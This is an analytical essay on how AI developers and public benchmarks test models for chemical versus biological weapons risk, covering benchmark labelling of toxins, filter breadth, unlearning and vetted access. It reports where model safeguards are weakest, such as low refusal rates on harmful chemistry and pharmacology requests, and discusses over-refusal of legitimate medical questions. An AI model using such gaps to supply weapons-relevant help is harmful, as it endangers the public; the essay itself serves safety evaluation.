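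Anthropic judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 against a threshold that covers both the chemical and biological domains. But the argument in both cards ends with the claim that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace the experts needed to develop novel *biological* weapons. The omission of chemical weapons may just be loose drafting, but one would also expect it from staff who have far more biological evidence to consider.

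Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, again gives a single verdict for chemical and biological risks in its summary. Anthropic treats the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2, says it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and applies the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the research groups Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Frontier Design had run the crop-disease exercises for the Mythos models, so its involvement doesn't by itself indicate more chemical testing.

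### Meta's tests of a programming model

Anthropic is not unusual in concentrating on biology. OpenAI says in its frameworks that it prioritises biological evaluations, and Meta does much the same.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small model for writing and analysing code. Meta released the model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. In the report's chapter on "Chemical & Biological" risks, Meta says it focuses on biological agents. The tests cover subjects such as virology, molecular biology, human pathogens and laboratory protocols. The only chemistry test is a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions, of which the model answered 64.6% correctly.

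Meta wanted to know whether releasing Code World Model would add to the risk from open models that people could already download. It compared the model with three of them, which scored between 65.9% and 76.5% on the same chemistry questions. The comparison gives limited support to Meta's conclusion, but Meta relied on only one exam for chemical weapons, compared with about ten for biological weapons.

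The chemistry result is also harder to interpret because it has no human expert score for comparison. It shows that Code World Model is a little worse than its competitors, but not whether any of them is dangerous. Meta does give expert scores for three demanding biology tests, and the model roughly matched them. On the VCT's text questions, for example, it scored 23.8% against the experts' 22%.

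One of Meta's own test sets includes toxins. Meta and outside specialists identified laboratory work relevant to high-risk bacteria, viruses and toxins, then wrote questions about substitutes with similar properties but less potential for harm. This is a good way to test practical knowledge without putting sensitive material in an exam. But Meta reports only one accuracy figure for each question format, so readers can't tell whether a model did badly on viruses and well on toxins.

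The shortage of chemical tests is more serious for an open model than for one on a company's own servers, because Meta can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Exams and written plans don't show whether a beginner could do the physical work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026, in which 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic material.

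The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core of the procedure. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people.

The result is reassuring but less precise than it looks. A rough calculation from those figures gives a 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double the rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that it gave them no help.

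The models are also old. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models are considerably more capable, and no comparable laboratory result for a 2026 model seems to be public.

No chemical equivalent of the biology trial seems to have been published either. Anthropic's chemistry trial was far smaller, and its participants were ten chemists with doctorates who worked on paper. Researchers could run a chemical laboratory trial by asking novices to carry out harmless procedures that require similar skills, just as the biology trial used stand-in tasks. It would be expensive, and the organisers would need to choose the procedures carefully, but the biology trial's organisers faced the same problems.

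Without such a trial, it is unclear whether the biological result applies to poisons. Novices in the biology trial may have failed because keeping cells alive and free of contamination takes practice. Chemical work has different practical difficulties, and AI might help less or more with those.

### Coverage by type of threat

The table below shows how closely each test relates to four groups of threats. "Direct" means the test concerns that group or harmless substitutes for it. "Indirect" means it measures a skill that might carry over to that group. "No" means nothing in the test's published description relates to the group. The ratings are judgements based on those descriptions.

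| Test | Pathogens | Toxins | Drugs and pesticides | Classical chemical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: three virology and DNA tests | Direct | No | No | No |
| Opus 5: RNA sequence design | Indirect | Indirect | No | No |
| Opus 5: viral shell prediction | Indirect | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1: chemical red-teaming | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably direct |
| Mythos 5: trial on novel chemical agents | No | Unclear | Unclear | Indirect |
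| Mythos 5 and 5.1: crop-disease exercise | Direct | No | No | No |
| Meta: virology and pathogen tests | Direct | No | No | No |
| Meta: test set on bacteria, viruses and toxins | Direct | Direct | No | No |
| Meta: chemistry questions | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably direct |
| Novice laboratory trial | Direct | No | No | No |

The tests in the table cover pathogens far better than any other category. One test definitely covers toxins directly, in a set that also includes microbes. None definitely covers drugs or pesticides, although red-teamers may well have asked about them.

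Much of the uncertainty on the chemical side comes from developers not saying which agents their experts considered. They have good reason to withhold the details, since a list of the agents that a model handles well would help people who want to cause harm. But they could report which broad groups the experts covered without naming any substance. A statement such as "The red-teamers considered toxins and pharmaceuticals as well as nerve agents" would reveal very little and would let outsiders replace several of the entries marked "unclear".

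The table also doesn't show how good each test is. A direct test can be poor, as the DNA test shows, and an afternoon of testing by a good chemist might be more informative than several exams.

### The case for testing biology first

The main reason to start with biology is that contagious agents can do harm on a larger scale. Experts' time is limited, and a developer that can run only a few serious tests should probably focus them on the threats that could kill millions. I find this a convincing argument about what to test first.

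Contagion is a weaker reason for testing only biology, since the scale of a pandemic is not evidence of how much a model could help with a chemical attack. It also doesn't justify neglecting toxins, which are no more contagious than sarin. Many taxonomies classify ricin as biological, but the argument from contagion gives a developer no more reason to test for it than for a nerve agent.

A better defence of skipping chemical tests is that the results might not affect any decisions. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, so it applies the associated safeguards whatever a chemical test would show. It also says, more generally, that a model's exact position matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place.

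Anthropic describes classifiers that block chemical material that is *not* dual use, which should include many questions about how to make a nerve agent. Drugs and pesticides are dual use almost by definition, and so are many toxins. Anthropic's monitoring might still catch someone who misused a conversation about them, and the model might refuse anyway. But blocking is weakest in these cases, so a test could well change what the company decides to block.

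The same difficulty arises with the stricter safeguards for Mythos 5. Anthropic introduced new classifiers to restrict the public version's help with advanced biology research but did not announce an equivalent for chemistry, even though the chemical red-teamers had given the model higher ratings than the biologists' median. The test results alone do not justify that choice, though the potential scale of a pandemic may.

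Another defence is that biological scores predict chemical ability. If they do, separate chemical tests would mostly duplicate the biological ones. There is some evidence for this. The four models in Meta's report finish in the same order on the public biology questions as on the chemistry questions:

| Model | Biology questions | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
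| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The agreement is only rough. The margins of error overlap, and Code World Model is 5 points behind the next model in biology but only about 1 point behind in chemistry. Four models and two exams are too few to establish whether general ability drives both scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if it does.

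In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5, chemists and biologists complained of many of the same faults, including inconsistent estimates, forgotten constraints in long sessions and a lack of original ideas. These look like general limitations, so a developer that detected them in biology could reasonably expect them in chemistry.

The higher chemical ratings for Mythos 5 are weak evidence against the assumption that biology always reaches a dangerous level first. Different people rated each domain, and the chemists may have been more generous. The ratings are still the most direct comparison available, and they count against using biology as an early warning for chemistry.

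Training can also affect one ability more than the other. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 for cybersecurity, and found it well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, though it matched Mythos 5 in many other areas. Something similar could happen with biology and chemistry. If a developer removed dangerous virology from a model's training data, the model's VCT score would probably fall, but its chemistry might be as good as before. The low score would then reflect a successful safety measure and would be almost no evidence of what the model knows about poisons. A model trained specifically for drug discovery would raise the same problem.

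If a general-purpose model scores high on biology, it is fair to suspect that it is also good at chemistry. But it may be good at chemistry despite a low biology score, particularly if the developer has taken steps to lower that score. For toxins, the inference depends on which toxin is involved, because skill in designing proteins is relevant to ricin, while skill with small molecules is more relevant to saxitoxin. A virology exam measures neither skill very directly.

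Developers could check with fairly little effort whether biological tests can stand in for chemical ones. They could write a private set of chemistry questions with separate sections on toxins, pharmaceuticals, pesticides and classical agents, measure how human chemists perform on it, and run it on each new model alongside the biological tests. If the chemical and biological scores rose and fell together over several models, including some with filtered training data, the biological tests would be a reasonable stand-in for at least the knowledge part of chemical risk. If they did not, the developer would know which section needed human testers. Specialists would need some time to write the questions, but the developer could then test a model like Opus 5 on chemistry even when it decides not to bring in experts.

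## How public benchmarks and content filters label questions

A public benchmark is a set of questions or requests that any developer can run on a model. The people who write one have to label each question, so they must decide whether ricin belongs with chemical weapons and where to put toxicology, pharmacology and pesticides. The label determines which score an answer counts towards. Companies face the same choice when they build content filters, which block some requests to a model, and a badly defined category can keep a pharmacist from getting an answer.

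### Where a toxin question would go

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with separate sections for biology and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,520 biology questions, 412 chemistry questions and a larger section on cybersecurity. Later testers used a version with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Meta's chemistry test for Code World Model also had 408 questions and was apparently the same set.

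WMDP has no category for toxins, so the label on a toxin question may depend as much on the question's subject as on the toxin. The biology categories are mostly research topics, such as virology, and Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that could start a pandemic. The chemistry categories mostly follow the stages of preparing a weapon, and they cover explosives as well as poisons. A question about a past ricin plot would fit the biology category for bioweapons and bioterrorism, while one about confirming the identity of a saxitoxin sample would fit the chemistry category for analysis.

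*HarmBench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has a single category called "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs", so requests about toxin weapons don't have to be classified as either chemical or biological. But the category also includes illegal drugs, so a model that refused every weapons request and answered most drug requests would get a middling score that reflected neither behavior. Anyone using the benchmark to study weapons would need to score weapons and drug requests separately.

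MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, also started with one broad class for all indiscriminate weapons. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) divides this class into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subclasses. Its examples are nerve gas for chemical weapons and anthrax for biological ones, so they don't show which subclass ricin belongs to. The class covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse making such a weapon, but not answers that merely contain facts about one. An accurate explanation of how ricin affects the body would therefore not count against a model.

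*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses finer divisions, with 500 harmful requests in each of six domains: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The chemistry domain is based on substances that a fire-safety standard rates highest for both flammability and instability. Most of these are explosives, so the domain has little to do with poisons. The biology domain covers infectious and parasitic diseases, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which used the benchmark. A ricin question has no obvious place in either domain, and a sarin question would not fit the chemistry domain any better.

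*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) labels its tasks by type of hazard, such as "neurotoxic", "vesicant" (blistering) and "asphyxiant". Saxitoxin would fit under "neurotoxic", but ricin, which stops cells from making proteins, has no clear label.

WMDP remains in use despite newer benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses WMDP's chemistry section to assess chemical weapons and reports that score separately from biology. It bases its biological weapons assessment on tests of knowledge, multi-step tasks, refusals and human uplift.

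### How filing changes a score

An example with invented figures shows why it matters how toxin questions are classified. Suppose a model takes a 200-question test and correctly answers 80 of the 100 biology questions, 30 of the 60 chemistry questions and 36 of the 40 toxin questions. The developer requires further chemical testing if the chemistry score reaches 60%.

| | Toxins under biology | Toxins under chemistry |
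|---|---|---|
| Biology score | 116 of 140 = 82.9% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Chemistry score | 30 of 60 = 50% | 66 of 100 = 66% |
| Score on all questions | 146 of 200 = 73% | 146 of 200 = 73% |
| Chemistry alarm at 60% | Does not sound | Sounds |

The model gives identical answers in both columns, but the alarm sounds only if the developer files toxins under chemistry. The biology score also changes, but less, because the biology section is larger. A biology alarm set at 82% would sound only if toxins were filed under biology. The choice of label could therefore change which group of specialists the model is sent to.

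Pooling all the questions removes the dependence on labels, but the resulting 73% doesn't show that the model is much better at biology than at chemistry. Neither way of filing the toxin questions shows that toxins are the model's best subject, at 90%. A separate toxin score would show this, although 40 questions give a fairly imprecise estimate. A multi-label scheme could count the toxin questions in both domains, which would give 82.9% for biology and 66% for chemistry. Both scores would trigger alarms, but the developer would have to remember that they share 40 questions.

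A developer could also wait to see the results before labeling questions as chemical or biological, which would make the alarm nearly useless. Publishing the labeling rule before testing would prevent this.

### The 2025 results by domain

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, ran biological and chemical benchmarks on 18 models in mid-2025. It tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives 21 sets of results. The models are now well behind the strongest ones, but the results can still be used to compare the biological and chemical domains.

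The lab put biology first, citing biological threats' low cost, ease of concealment, potential virulence and capacity to disrupt society. It added chemistry for more complete coverage. Biology therefore got two experiments, one on laboratory troubleshooting and one on hazardous knowledge, while chemistry got one, on knowledge. The argument about disruption is strong for contagious agents. The other three reasons are weaker grounds for putting biology first, since some poisons are also cheap and easy to hide, and virulence is a property of pathogens. The lab did not compare the two domains on any of the four points.

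The table shows six of the models. The knowledge columns give the share of WMDP questions each model answered correctly, and the refusal columns give the share of explicitly harmful questions from another benchmark, SciKnowEval, that it declined to answer.

| Model | Biology knowledge | Chemistry knowledge | Biology refusals | Chemistry refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 71.8% | 100% | 45.4% |
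| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87.1% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3% | 78.9% | 84.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 69.9% | 93.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 79.4% | 42.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 53.2% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Human experts | 60.5% | 43.3% | Not given | Not given |

All 18 models beat the experts in both domains. The result is less alarming because each expert score comes from only two people, who worked without outside resources. The lab also cites earlier studies in which models gave people no significant uplift over using the internet, even though GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly.

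The knowledge scores provide better evidence than Meta's four models did on whether biology results can stand in for chemistry results. Across the 21 sets of results, the correlation between the two WMDP scores is about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that knows a lot of hazardous biology therefore usually knows a lot of hazardous chemistry too. The match is not exact, since o4-mini came first in biology and sixth in chemistry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. Both scores also come from multiple-choice questions in the same benchmark, and several of the models are close relatives, so the correlation probably overstates how well biology results would predict chemistry results in general.

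In all 21 cases, the model refused a smaller share of the harmful chemistry questions than of the harmful biology questions. The median refusal rate was 79% for biology and 10% for chemistry. GPT-4o would look very cautious to someone who tested it only on the biology questions. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that the models had weaker safeguards for chemistry.

The lab's own SoSBench results complicate that conclusion, because the models refused a larger share of the chemistry requests than of the biology requests in 18 of the 21 cases. DeepSeek-V3, for example, refused 48% of the chemistry requests and 13% of the biology requests. One likely reason is that the chemistry requests in SoSBench concern explosives, and developers have long trained models to refuse such requests. The biology requests may also be less obviously dangerous. Whether a model seems more careful about chemistry or biology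 can thus depend on the benchmark's definitions of the two subjects.

The lab also split toxicity questions between the two fields, putting a test on whether proteins are toxic under biology and a test on whether other molecules are toxic under chemistry. This split is by molecular type, the same criterion that separates ricin from saxitoxin. The best score was 91.0% on the protein test and 62.9% on the molecule test. The difference may reflect the tests more than the models, since neither test had a human score for comparison.

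Where the protein test is filed can change a real result, as in the invented example. The lab calculated a safety score by averaging each model's error rates on the knowledge tests with its refusal rates, and treated a score below a set line as a warning. The biology line was 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed with about 56.5%. If the lab had filed the protein test under chemistry and recalculated the biology line the same way, the line would have been 66.5% and the model's score 66.1%, which would have triggered the warning. Including the protein test in biology made Claude Sonnet 4 look safer because it did relatively badly on that test. In chemistry, the model scored below the line wherever the test was filed.

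A difference of less than half a point is trivial, and the lab calls its lines preliminary, but a developer using such a line to decide on safeguards would have reached a different decision about the same model.

### Broad and narrow filters

A content filter checks a user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it assigns to a forbidden class. With a broad class such as "toxic substances", the filter may block a doctor who asks about insecticide poisoning, a pharmacist who asks what dose of fentanyl is dangerous, or a food inspector who asks about saxitoxin in mussels. A narrow class such as "chemical weapons" lets these questions through, but the filter may then miss someone who asks about the same drug or toxin in order to hurt people.

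In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reported that xAI used narrow filters for Grok 4, aimed separately at biological and chemical weapons. Narrow filters suit a company that wants to serve scientists, but both could miss ricin, much as Robinson thought toxins slipped between the two weapons treaties.

In SoSBench, Jiang and colleagues measured how often 26 models gave answers that violated a safety policy, as judged by another AI model. For 24 of the 26, the rate was highest in pharmacology. GPT-5 gave such answers to 41.8% of the pharmacology requests, compared with 12.2% in chemistry and 10.8% in biology. For Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning, the rates were 28.8%, 12.8% and 14.6%.

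Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness to earlier benchmarks, which paid less attention to such domains. That is plausible, since developers tend to improve what they measure. But a developer may also have chosen to be more permissive about drugs because most people who ask about them have good reasons. All of SoSBench's requests are harmful, so it can't separate these explanations, and a model that refused every question about medicine, including how much paracetamol to take, would get a perfect score.

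Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of the harmful chemistry questions in Shanghai AI Lab's tests and scored lowest of the 18 models on both WMDP sections. It may have recognised dangerous questions unusually well, or it may have refused many ordinary chemistry questions too. To find out, a tester would have to run a matched set of legitimate questions and report the share refused, known as the over-refusal rate. For borderline agents, it would be useful to compare requests about the same substance for different purposes.

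A broad filter can wrongly block many legitimate questions even if its error rate is low, because legitimate questions greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 questions a day about drugs and poisons, 20 of them from people who intend harm. The table compares two filters.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful questions blocked | 90% | 50% |
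| Share of legitimate questions blocked | 5% | 0.2% |
| Harmful questions blocked per day | 18 | 10 |
| Legitimate questions blocked per day | About 5,000 | About 200 |

The broad filter stops eight more harmful questions a day, but it also stops about 4,800 more legitimate ones, or 600 for each harmful one. A company might accept that ratio if the eight questions could contribute to a pandemic. It would be harder to justify for information that anyone can find in a pharmacology textbook. How broad a filter should be therefore depends on the harm at stake, which is an argument for making the class for contagious pathogens broader than the one for drugs.

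### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers can also try to remove knowledge of a subject from a model, a method called unlearning. Li and colleagues applied it to hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in two models. In the larger model, Yi-34B, the WMDP biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The chemistry score fell only slightly, from 54.4% to 50.2%.

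This is direct evidence that a low biology score may be a poor guide to a model's chemistry ability once a developer has deliberately lowered that score. If the developer counted ricin as biological, the model might also lose information about ricin, whereas a chemical label would probably leave that information in place.

The unlearning method also removed too much. Yi-34B's score on an ordinary virology exam fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, though its college biology score fell only from 88.2% to 81.9%. A medical student might notice the loss more than an attacker, especially if the attacker had other sources. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They did not test pharmacology separately, but their concern seems at least as relevant there, since drugs and poisons often act on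 the same parts of the body.

### Access for vetted researchers

If a filter or unlearning would block legitimate work, a developer can offer a less restricted model to people it has checked. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users a model without the hazardous knowledge, and giving approved users, such as virologists and security testers, the full version under strict rules. They noted that OpenAI had already given some testers less restricted versions of GPT-4. Anthropic's later safety standard also provided for "trusted users", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 alongside a more heavily guarded public version follows a similar pattern.

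Vetting users helps most with dual-use questions because it adds information the question lacks. A toxicologist and a poisoner might ask about saxitoxin in the same words, so no filter could tell them apart from the text alone. A developer that knows who is asking can at least consider the likely purpose, as gene-synthesis companies do when they check a customer, and so apply something like the intended-use test.

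The checks are difficult. Li and colleagues wrote that a developer would have to verify both the identity and the intentions of its customers. A university or hospital can confirm that someone works there, but it can't guarantee what they will do. Vetting also favours people at large institutions. A country pharmacist or a small firm testing shellfish may have an equally good reason to ask but less time to apply. For routine questions about medicines and food safety, a more accurate filter would help more people than an approval scheme.

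Approval schemes need a rule for borderline agents too. If a company grants access by domain and its filter labels ricin as biological, a toxicologist approved for chemistry will still be refused answers about ricin. The company could instead grant access by type of work, so that approval for toxicology covers ricin, saxitoxin and organophosphates but not advanced virology.
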